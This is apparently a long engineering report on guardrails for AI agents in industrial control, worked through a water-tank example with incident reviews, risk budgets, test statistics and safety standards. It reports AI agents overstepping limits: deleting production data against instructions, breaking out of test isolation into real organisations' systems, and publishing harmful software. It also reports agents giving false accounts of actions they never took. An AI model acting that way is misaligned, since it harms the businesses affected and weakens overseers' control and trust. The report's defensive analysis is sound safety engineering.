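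The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed. This explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the model produced it afterwards, and agents in the South Korean plant trial reported setpoint changes they had never made. The request itself is better evidence, and Crane and Abdelwahab agree on what it was.

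A narrower token would have prevented the deletion. Crane writes that customers could not limit Railway's tokens to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project and environment, but admits that this option wasn't obvious when creating one. On either account, the token allowed far more than managing web addresses required.

A delay would have made the deletion easy to undo. Railway already gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but an employee confirmed in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that this applied only to deletions made through the website. Requests from programs took effect immediately. Another customer had lost live data in the same way eleven days earlier while trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes, and wrote in *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), "I deleted the wrong one." A delay on every deletion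 would have protected both customers, whereas a rule aimed only at AI agents might not have helped the earlier one.

Crane believed that the backups had disappeared with the volume, and restored a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday, rental firms had no booking records for the customers at their counters, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data after that Saturday, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

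Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and to the deletion of backups. A waterworks could use a similar delay for deleting a PLC program or an alarm history, but not for commands that must take effect immediately.

### Two disputes at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). The company says it affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it.

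These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a misconfigured role is a failed access control whether a person or an agent uses it. The Decoder, again citing the Financial Times, adds that the agent had its operator's permissions and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes normally require. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. In experiments, reviewers often approve bad requests, so narrower permissions for the agent would probably protect the service more than the extra review does. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools, which Amazon denies.

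The second dispute, in March 2026, was about outages of Amazon's shopping site. Amazon says that none involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for an internal meeting, and that somebody had deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The deletion doesn't settle what caused the outages, since whoever made it may have been correcting a mistake or hiding one.

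An assistant at the water works that answers from an old manual could fail in the same way. A filter that compares each answer with its source would pass the answer, because the source is wrong too. Showing engineers the page and its date might help more. Amazon also says its systems let the engineer's mistake affect more than it should have, which suggests that a limit on the reach of a single change was missing or too loose. The company updated its internal guidance and denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

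### Closed tests with an open connection

To test how well their models can break into computers, AI companies set them exercises on the networks of invented companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments.

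Network isolation was supposed to contain these models on its own. Anthropic had left off the filters and monitoring it uses for released models, because the tests measure what a model can do without them. The company says its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, but gives no test results to support this. It also did not monitor the runs in real time. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found them in late July, within two days of starting to look. The two organisations it had been able to contact had not noticed anything.

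In four of the six runs, Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognised that the target was real but carried on. In another, Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry's security software removed it. In the last run, a newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds that model's decision encouraging but warns against drawing conclusions from uncontrolled cases. Only one of the six runs ended because the model recognised the problem, so closing the connection would have been a more reliable safeguard than the model's judgement.

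Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, also during tests by Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google told reporters it had not needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked. Gemini stopped in each case before doing further damage.

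Ariel Assaraf, interviewed by Help Net Security, finds it encouraging that Gemini stopped but points out that it had already crossed the boundary. He lists the controls that were missing outside the model, including network isolation, a list of permitted targets and an independent check before each action. A plant operator would have good reason to agree. If an agent meant to work on a simulator logs in to a live PLC and then stops, the plant has had a near miss, and its access control has failed.

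Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents in tests involving Irregular, according to Hindustan Times. Irregular said the problem in the Gemini tests was the same one that had affected other AI companies. This is a common-cause failure, because companies that seemed to have separate safeguards depended on the same supplier. Irregular says it has fixed all known issues on its side. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes a Google vice president as saying that the supplier has changed its testing processes.

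Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It has promised more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic also temporarily halted training and made organisational changes.

A different failure had prompted Anthropic's review. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Checking the connections beforehand would probably have revealed the open path in the Anthropic tests, but not the flaw at OpenAI. A plant can easily do this check by having somebody sit at the computer where the agent will run and try to reach the internet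 and the PLCs.

### The failures by type of guardrail

The table sorts the main cases by type of guardrail. It also includes the intrusion at the Monterrey water utility.

| Type of guardrail | Absent, switched off or misconfigured | Worked, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Anthropic's usual filters, which it left off during tests | Security software at the public registry, after about an hour |
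| Access control | The token at PocketOS; the role at Amazon; network isolation in the Anthropic and Google tests | The login on the gateway towards the plant's controls in Monterrey |
| Action limit | A delay on deletions requested by programs at Railway; a limit on how far one change could spread at Amazon's shopping site | None in these cases |
| Procedural check | A second approval at Amazon's cloud unit; a check that the wiki was up to date | None in these cases |

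The most serious failures in the table involved access controls, but the table is not a sample of all incidents, so the proportions mean little. Monterrey is the only industrial site in it, and a person was directing that attack. The other cases are still relevant to a plant, because an agent that finds an access token with broad permissions on an engineer's laptop could use it on a controller as easily as on a database.

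### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

When a guardrail prevents an accident, there is often nothing to investigate, so records of success are less common. One of the clearest comes from fighter aircraft. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged jet into the ground because they fainted in a tight turn, lost their sense of direction or concentrated too hard on a target. Fabara, writing for the US Air Force's 412th Test Wing, counts 34 such F-16 crashes and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

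The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times normal gravity. This is similar to handing a tank to a simpler controller, except that the guardrail overrides a human pilot instead of an AI. When a student pilot in Arizona fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre, the system started the recovery. The pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder.

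The Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in late 2014. By 2019, it had saved seven aircraft and eight pilots, according to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), and NASA put the number of lives at nine soon afterwards. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, while Lockheed Martin reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Lockheed Martin's count already exceeds an earlier projection of 11 F-16s and nine pilots saved over the aircraft's remaining service life. Technicians were still maintaining the system in March 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

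Someone has to judge whether each of these aircraft would otherwise have crashed. There is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious in a dive. A distracted pilot might have looked up in time, but this is less likely because the system waits until an alert pilot would already have acted. A guardrail that acted much earlier would intervene more often, but fewer of its interventions would be convincing as saves.

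### Why the guardrail waits

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. An unconscious pilot could not respond, and other pilots found the warnings so early and annoying that they ignored them or switched the system off. Burns, whose team worked on the replacement, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that these systems had not changed the number of crashes per flight hour. Her team concluded that a successful system had to be "nuisance free" and able to take control.

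A nuisance activation is an intervention that the pilot didn't need, the equivalent of a false alarm. Air Combat Command lists activating only when necessary as one of the system's requirements. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks avoiding nuisances above recovering the aircraft. This ranking makes sense because annoyed pilots may switch the system off. Suppose one version could prevent 98% of crashes but half the pilots switched it off, while another could prevent 90% and everybody left it on. The first would prevent 49% of crashes across the fleet and the second 90%.

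*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes how engineers set a measurable definition of a nuisance. They measured the time left before the last possible moment for a recovery. An aircraft that began its recovery at that moment would just scrape the ground. Pilots flew test runs and rated the timing of each recovery, their own anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre felt. From these ratings, the engineers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time left than that is nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

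The same reasoning applies to the water tank, where the monitor hands control to the simpler controller above 3.50 m. A handover at 3.0 m would feel safer but interrupt normal filling every night, and somebody might eventually disable the monitor. The late setting is acceptable only if the engineers have timed the valve correctly, just as the jet needs an accurate map.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Air Force and NASA crews triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of early flight tests. That is more than 11 an hour, far more than any pilot would need in service. Such tests can show how the recovery itself performs, but only years of ordinary flying can establish how often pilots need it and how often it bothers them.

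The published record of those years is incomplete. Lockheed Martin does not report flight hours or the total numbers of interventions, nuisance activations and crashes that happened despite the system. It developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, so the main counts come from organisations with an interest in the result. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents, but checking that requires the number of crashes it failed to prevent as well as the number of saves. For example, if the system had saved 12 aircraft and missed three, it would have prevented 80%.

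A count of zero can also be misleading. Asia Times reported in mid-2020 that Auto GCAS had not yet saved an F-35A, although 92% of US Air Force and Air National Guard F-35As had software capable of running it. On the F-16, the system made seven saves in about five years across roughly 600 aircraft, or one save per 430 aircraft-years. At that rate, a fleet of 200 would average one save about every two years, so it would not be unusual to have none in the first year.

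### An AI pilot behind the same limit

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a version of the jet that engineers use for experiments. According to the paper, limits of this general kind can supervise both human pilots and complex flight controllers whose safety is hard to verify.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) analyzed the hazards of a planned type of test before the equipment was built. In this hypothetical test, called Have Leash, a neural network would fly an aircraft while a separate system monitored its state and intervened when necessary. The paper explains that flying the network for long enough to prove it safe is impractical, because conventional verification might require hundreds of billions of hours of testing. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 11,000 years to complete even 100 billion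 hours.

The success of Auto GCAS with human pilots is encouraging for such designs, but it does not apply directly to AI pilots, which might need the guardrail far more often. Trained pilots rarely fly toward the ground by mistake, whereas the safety layer in the South Korean plant trial refused 25 of the agents' 61 commands.

A limit that fails once in every thousand demands would fail about once in a thousand years if it faced one demand a year, but almost nine times a year if it faced one an hour. An engineer who wants to reuse a proven action limit with an AI controller should therefore estimate how often the AI will run into it.

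Auto GCAS lets pilots cancel a recovery, which makes sense because a pilot may see something that the map omits. An operator at the water works might need a similar override when a sensor is faulty, but giving it to the AI agent would defeat the purpose of the limit.

### Which guardrails companies adopt

Supplier announcements give some idea of what engineering companies are trying. In an article on Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, IT-Online lists engineering software makers such as Siemens, Dassault Systèmes, Cadence and Synopsys among more than 100 organisations "working with" its technologies. The energy companies on the list include Hitachi Energy, Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy. Figure, Gecko Robotics and Skild AI are using part of the platform to build safety controls into robots.

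The platform includes software that limits what an agent can reach and a watchdog on a separate processor. According to Nvidia, the watchdog can stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted area. Using separate hardware is good practice because a fault in the agent's computer is less likely to disable the watchdog too. But "working with" could mean anything from a first meeting to daily use, and it is unclear from the list whether any of these companies has put such a guardrail between an agent and a machine.

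A survey could show how widely AI guardrails are used in engineering if it sampled engineering organisations in general, not just one supplier's customers. Asked "Do you use AI guardrails?", an engineer with a sentence in a system prompt might answer yes, while another with a flow limit in a PLC might answer no because the plant installed the limit long before it had any AI. A much clearer question would be "Which commands from an AI system can software outside it block, and when did it last block one?" Rahman and colleagues' survey of software practitioners covered a narrower subject, the review of AI-written changes.

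Assaraf describes a supplier that stopped requiring human approval for every action on a live system because the rule, though safe, made agents nearly useless during incidents, when engineers needed quick answers. He now recommends letting agents run approved read-only queries automatically, checking reversible changes more closely and requiring human approval for irreversible ones. By that standard, the deletion at PocketOS would have needed human approval. He gives no figures for how the change affected errors.

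### The missing counts

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells products for controlling AI agents, so it has a reason to look for such cases. More importantly, nobody can calculate the risk from this count without knowing how many tasks agents carried out. The failure rate would be about one in 5,300 if they carried out a million tasks, but one in 5.3 million if they carried out a billion.

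Anthropic's disclosure is unusual in giving the total number of runs reviewed, 141,006. Six of them, about one in 23,500, ended with the model in a real system, but this is not the rate at which the isolation failed. Anthropic says the model could have obtained internet access in the runs it reviewed, but doesn't say how many had a live connection. If 600 did, for example, one in a hundred of those ended with the model in a real system.

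The cases that reach the public are also a biased selection. Google's incidents took four months to become public, and might have taken longer without a newspaper report. The people who write the reports usually have something at stake. Crane had consulted lawyers, Railway wanted to keep its customers, and Amazon was responding to a newspaper. Their accounts are most reliable where both sides agree, as they do about the token at PocketOS.

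Counts of prevented harm are also missing. Some Railway users have presumably deleted a volume on its website and restored it within 48 hours, so the delay saved their data. Abdelwahab doesn't say how many, though the company could probably count them. Refusals in a log are weaker evidence of prevented harm, since a refused command might have been harmless. Assaraf's team compares the log of an agent's actions and refusals with later incidents, reversals and human corrections. At the works, that would mean asking the operator after each refusal whether the command would have caused trouble, and recording the answer.

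Even a full count of incidents would not show whether agents make more mistakes than people. Amazon argues that its misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change, and the Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume made such a mistake. Comparing the two would require knowing how many changes agents and people each made with similar permissions, and how many of those went wrong.

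Aviation has a standard way to make one such comparison, between having a guardrail and not having it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes the measure used for systems that keep aircraft from hitting each other. A near mid-air collision is an event in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Engineers simulate many encounters with and without the system and calculate

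risk ratio = (probability of a near collision with the system) / (probability without it)

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 0.1 means it prevents nine in ten near collisions. Engineers also count alerts in encounters that were never dangerous, so that a system cannot score well by intervening all the time.

The works could do the same for the action limit on its tank. Suppose it simulates 1,000 nights of the AI system's commands, and the tank overflows on 40 nights without the limit and on two with it, a risk ratio of 0.05. The works should also count how often the limit intervened on the 960 nights when the tank did not overflow without it. Nobody would switch off the limit on a real tank to get a comparison group, so the ratio depends on the simulator. The works can check the simulator against its own records by replaying the nights when the real limit intervened.

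## How evidence becomes a decision to use a system

Before the assistant at the water works may change the inflow to the tank, somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. That evidence may include a calculation for the trip that shuts the inlet valve, test results for the filter, and results from a month of planted requests used to test the operators. None of these is enough for the decision on its own. Process engineers have an established sequence of steps for combining such evidence, and most of it applies to AI.

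### Defining the use and the tolerable harm

"AI for tank control" is too vague to assess. A better definition is that the assistant proposes an inflow for the north tank once an hour, between 20 and 100 cubic metres an hour, that an operator approves each change, and that the assistant has no other access to the equipment. Running the south tank would be a different use that needs its own assessment.

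CISA illustrates this step with a fictional organisation that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The organisation names the people a failure would affect and sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It also requires false alarms to be rare. With these targets, the organisation can conclude from a trial that the AI isn't worth having.

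Engineers at the works then list the hazards by asking, for each kind of proposal, what would happen if the inflow were too high, too low, late, missing or in the wrong unit. Too much water floods the pump room, and too little leaves the town short. The list should also include deliberate misuse. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the first part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508, requires the hazard analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions.

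The next step is to set the tolerable frequency of harm. Suppose managers decide that the tank may flood the pump room, where a fitter could be working, no more than 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years on average. IEC 61508 does not supply this number. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, describes tolerable risk as a level that people accept in a given context. Managers should set the number before they see any test results, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose one that the equipment already meets.

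### A risk budget for the tank

A risk budget divides the work of reaching the tolerable frequency among the guardrails. Suppose the assistant makes ten unsafe proposals a year. A filter misses 0.1 of them, and an operator who reviews the rest misses 0.1. Behind both is a hard-wired trip, a float switch on its own circuit that shuts the inlet valve without any software, and it fails on 0.01 of demands. If the failures are independent, the frequency of harm is

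10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

This is half the tolerable frequency. But the proposals that get past the filter are probably the ones that look most ordinary, and they may look ordinary to the operator too. If the operator misses half of what the filter missed, the result is 0.005 a year, two and a half times the tolerable frequency, even though neither guardrail has become worse on average.

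| Case | Calculation | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.001 |
| The operator misses half of what the filter missed | 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 | 0.005 |
| The same, with the trip tested four times a year instead of once | 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.0025 | 0.00125 |
| One unsafe proposal in 100 comes from a faulty sensor that every guardrail relies on | 10 × 0.01 | 0.1 |

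More frequent tests help because a trip can be broken for months before anyone notices. If a trip develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average and the plant tests the trip once a year, the fault lasts about six months before a test finds it, so the trip is out of action about 1% of the time. Testing every three months cuts this to 0.25%, provided the test finds every fault.

The shared sensor uses up far more of the budget. Even if it causes only one unsafe proposal in 100, it leads to a flood every ten years, and a better filter would not change that. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on common-cause failures to its part on hardware.

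### What a clean test proves

The budget requires a miss rate for each guardrail, and a test with no misses does not prove that the rate is zero. If a guardrail misses a share *p* of harmful outputs, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent test cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Engineers can rule out a miss rate of *p* with 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%. For small values of *p*, that takes about 3/*p* test cases with no misses.

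| Claim to support | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

About 300 trials without a miss therefore support the claim that the miss rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%. A team that has seen one miss after 299 tests has to reach 473 tests in total without another to make the same claim, and it should decide in advance when it will stop. If it fixes the filter after the miss, it should start counting again with fresh cases, because the earlier tests were of a different filter.

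These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose an engineer writes 30 unsafe proposals and has software reword each one 100 times. If the filter's output depends on the proposal and not on the wording, the resulting 3,000 test cases provide only as much evidence as 30, which supports a miss rate below about 10%. Omissions matter just as much. If 5% of real unsafe proposals arise during pump repairs, which the tests left out, and the filter misses all of those, its true miss rate is at least 5% however many tests it has passed.

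Testing the whole system directly would take too long. The works would need about 1,500 years without a flood to show from the operating record alone that floods occur less than 0.002 times a year. Engineers therefore estimate the parts separately and multiply the estimates.

### Testing the guardrails together

The works cannot determine from separate tests of the filter and the operator whether its budget is 0.001 or 0.005. It has to test the operator on the proposals that the filter missed.

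Suppose the works prepares 300 unsafe proposals and the filter misses 30. In a planted test, the operators review all 300 without knowing the filter's verdicts and also miss 30, so each guardrail has a miss rate of 10%. Both guardrails missed 15 of the same proposals. The operators therefore missed 15 of the 270 proposals that the filter caught (5.6%) and 15 of the 30 that it missed (50%). With only 30 cases in the second group, the operators' true miss rate for such proposals could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%.

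In service the filter would remove the bad requests it caught, so operators would see fewer of them than in this test and might become less attentive. The works could check for this later by mixing a few bad requests that the filter had missed in with ordinary ones. A combined test should also include the trip, with somebody lifting the float by hand while the assistant, the filter and the operator's screen are all running. This can reveal, for example, that the assistant responds to the closed valve by asking for more inflow.

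### Trial without authority, then a limited release

The works next runs the assistant on live data without letting it change anything. Operators fill the tank as before, and engineers log every proposal and judge afterwards whether it would have been safe. CISA recommends testing in several stages before a system reaches the live plant. Operators should begin on infrastructure built for testing, where simple models allow quick repetition, then move to more realistic non-production systems, including ones with real controller hardware. They should move the AI into production for further tests only after enough testing on those systems.

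A trial without authority gives the first real estimate of how many unsafe proposals to expect. If the assistant makes five in six months, the best estimate is ten a year, but the true rate could be from about 3 to 23. At 23 a year, even the budget that assumes independent failures would exceed the tolerable frequency. A six-month trial may also miss the season with the most storms.

During such a trial, as in tests with recorded readings, the assistant's proposals do not affect the tank's level. Once the assistant is in control, a slightly high inflow at midnight could lead to an unfamiliar level at four in the morning. Engineers can check for this beforehand by letting the assistant run a simulated tank for many nights.

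The first release should therefore be narrower than the eventual intended use. The assistant might start with inflows of 60 to 80 cubic metres an hour, on weekday shifts only, and managers could widen the range after three months if the log supports it.

The works should also write down beforehand what would make it withdraw the assistant. If unsafe proposals average ten a year, four or more in one month would happen by chance only about once in a hundred months, so four in a month is a reasonable trigger. If the guardrails fail independently, the budget gives 0.1 demands on the trip a year, or a 10% chance of at least one in the first year. If the operator misses half of what the filter missed, the chance is 39%. A single activation of the trip is therefore a good reason to stop the assistant and check whether the guardrails fail together, though it does not prove that they do.

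CISA likewise advises plants to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and to have mechanisms for switching any AI-enabled process back to traditional automation or manual control. It wants plants to add the ways the AI could fail, and how to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety and incident procedures. It warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills needed to run equipment by hand, so manual control can become a less reliable fallback when it goes unused. Having each shift fill the tank by hand once a month would keep those skills in practice and show whether the handover works.

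### What to repeat when the model changes

A new model version can make different mistakes from the old one, and the filter and the operators may be worse at catching them. This has little effect on the trip, because its float and valve do not depend on the model. The table shows a reasonable minimum for the works.

| Change | Evidence to collect again | Evidence that remains valid |
|---|---|---|
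| New model version | Filter tests, combined test with operators, trial without authority | Valve timing and the trip's failure record |
| New instructions or manuals for the assistant | Tests on the affected kinds of proposal, then a shorter trial | Valve timing and the trip's failure record |
| New filter or threshold | Filter tests and combined test | Count of unsafe proposals, valve timing |
| Longer shifts or fewer operators | Combined test | Filter tests, valve timing |
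| New valve or a lower level limit | Trip calculation and tests, and the definition of an unsafe proposal | Filter tests, if that definition stays the same |

Repeating the tests is useful only if the plant knows that something has changed. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract can require notice of new versions and enough time to test them. CISA suggests that suppliers disclose signs that their AI gives improper advice, and that plants control when AI features are on or off. The plant should also keep some test cases secret, because a supplier that has seen all of them may have tuned the new version to pass.

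ISO/IEC warns that letting a model continue to learn while in use undermines verification and validation, because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. The simplest solution is to freeze the model and treat each update as a change to the system. Even a frozen model can become less accurate when conditions at the plant change, for example when a new housing estate alters the pattern of demand.

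### Advice from security agencies and the case for a limited AI controller

In voluntary guidance published in December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies wrote that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that models can generate plausible but false answers. The agencies advise plants to limit active control by AI unless a person is in the loop. Where AI updates control logic, they want safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to create points at which a person can intervene. NSA (2025), summarising the guidance, tells operators to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

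The opposing case is that nobody needs to prove the AI safe if a separate limit is good enough. Engineers can calculate how a trip will behave, and an independent body can certify it against a standard. Human approval has weaknesses, including automation bias, and is too slow for some processes. ASTM International already publishes F3269, a standard practice for runtime assurance in aircraft.

However bad the AI is, it cannot flood the tank more often than the tank's trip breaks down. An AI that tried to overfill the tank every hour would expose any hidden fault in the trip within an hour. The trip develops such a fault once in 50 years on average, so the tank would flood about 0.02 times a year.

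But 0.02 is ten times the tolerable frequency. Testing the trip more often would not help, because the AI would overfill the tank before the next test found the fault. The works would need a trip that develops a dangerous fault only once in 500 years, so in this example an unproven controller requires a better trip than a controller that seldom makes mistakes. The calculation also covers only faults that appear at random and stay until somebody repairs them. If foam on the water sometimes delays the float, an AI that often creates foam could cause a flood each time. A valve that closes every hour also wears out sooner than one that closes every ten years. The trip also does not prevent the AI from running the tank dry.

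Although their conclusions differ, both positions keep safety decisions away from the LLM and require a fallback that works without the AI. In the second arrangement, the AI chooses an inflow, but the float switch controls when the valve shuts. The positions still disagree about whether a person should approve ordinary control actions. For an inflow that changes once an hour, the works loses little by following the agencies' advice. If the process leaves no time for a proper review, the plant should either certify a suitable limit or leave the AI out.

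### What functional-safety standards cover

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable protective systems, and many industries base their own standards on it. Much like the steps above, it covers a plant's life from the initial concept through hazard analysis, allocation of safety requirements, installation, validation, operation and modification to decommissioning.

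The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The measure that applies to a function depends on how often the function has to act, and low demand means no more than once a year.

| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
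| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The trip behind the filter and the operator faces few demands, and its failure probability of 0.01 falls in the range for SIL 1. The trip for the unproven AI controller faces many demands. One dangerous failure in 500 years, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, falls in the range for SIL 2. A low failure rate alone does not qualify a trip for a level, because the standard also sets requirements for avoiding design and software mistakes.

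The IEC draft does not let anyone claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ for a single low-demand system. Demonstrating even that figure by testing would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. The draft acknowledges that nobody can generally quantify the probability of systematic failures, such as a programming error that always appears under the same conditions. A plant that has met all the requirements may still claim the target failure probability, so a certificate is partly evidence of how carefully people worked. The draft does not consider human factors in detail, so the works has to supply its own figure for the operator's miss rate in the risk budget.

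AI is new to the standard, and the draft sorts software into technology classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards, and the draft applies to it directly. Class II covers AI that needs additional methods, and the draft applies to it only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III covers AI for which no adequate set of methods is known. The draft does not apply to Class III software, though its safety levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it. An LLM would be hard to place in Class I or II at present.

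The 2024 report ISO/IEC TR 5469 also considers what the AI is used for. The examples in the last column are for the water works.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A model decides when the trip shuts the valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model looks for signs that the float is sticking |
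| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | An LLM drafts the program for a safety PLC |
| C | Not part of a safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The assistant's proposals change how often the trip must act |
| D | Separated so that it cannot affect a safety function | The assistant answers questions from exported data |

The assistant that proposes inflows is at level C, which the report illustrates with a change in the demand on a safety system. The count of unsafe proposals therefore belongs in the safety assessment, even though the trip contains no AI.

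For AI inside a safety function, the report divides building and running the system into three stages and derives acceptance criteria for each. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) lists some of the questions the criteria must answer, such as which inputs the test covers, what counts as a correct output and when verification is complete. For a camera system, Mariani suggests measuring performance on single pixels, images, image sequences and whole datasets. For the tank, a test might measure performance on single readings, nights and seasons, because a small average error can hide a large error on one night.

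The report sets no binding requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements in Part 1. The German standards body, DIN, still lists that part as a project on its *Artificial intelligence* page. BSI, the British standards body, says the series applies to all types of AI unless otherwise specified and gives particular detail on machine learning. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

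The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on the final text of Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and IEC registered the final text of the software part for approval on 1 June. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, though its account of the earlier drafts is out of date. The 2010 edition applies until the new one is published. If the new edition appears before TS 22440 and keeps the draft's wording, it will refer users of Class II AI to requirements that are not yet published.

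### Aviation guidance and European law

Aviation authorities are also starting with limited uses. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that continues to learn in service, and proposes to gain experience with lower-risk uses first. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on formal specifications. Neither the roadmap nor the 2024 guidance is binding in itself, and aircraft must still meet the ordinary certification rules.

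ISO (2021) explains how to include machine learning in a machine's risk assessment when the designers have confined the machine to specific limits. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, takes a similar approach to machines whose behaviour evolves through learning. These machines must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. If a component uses self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function, an outside body must assess it before it goes on sale. That rule does not cover a fixed float switch, so manufacturers have another reason to keep learning systems out of the safety function.

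The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. From 2 December 2027, suppliers of such systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy. The Act is less clear about an assistant that proposes inflows while a separate trip protects the tank, so a European works using one would need legal advice.

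### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The IEC draft mentions it as one way to demonstrate conformity, with "clear, comprehensive and defensible arguments, supported by evidence". The main benefit of a safety case is that people must state which conclusion each piece of evidence supports and what would make that conclusion wrong.

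At the works, the main claim would be that the assistant can propose inflows for the north tank without causing the pump room to flood more than 0.002 times a year. Five smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The trip shuts the valve before the tank overflows | Calculation from the tank's dimensions and the measured closing time | The valve slows down with age |
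| The trip fails on no more than 0.25% of demands | Failure records for its parts and a test every three months | The test misses one kind of fault |
| The filter misses no more than 10% of unsafe proposals | Tests on proposals from the works | A new model makes unfamiliar mistakes |
| The operators catch at least half of what the filter misses | Planted requests | Shifts become busier |
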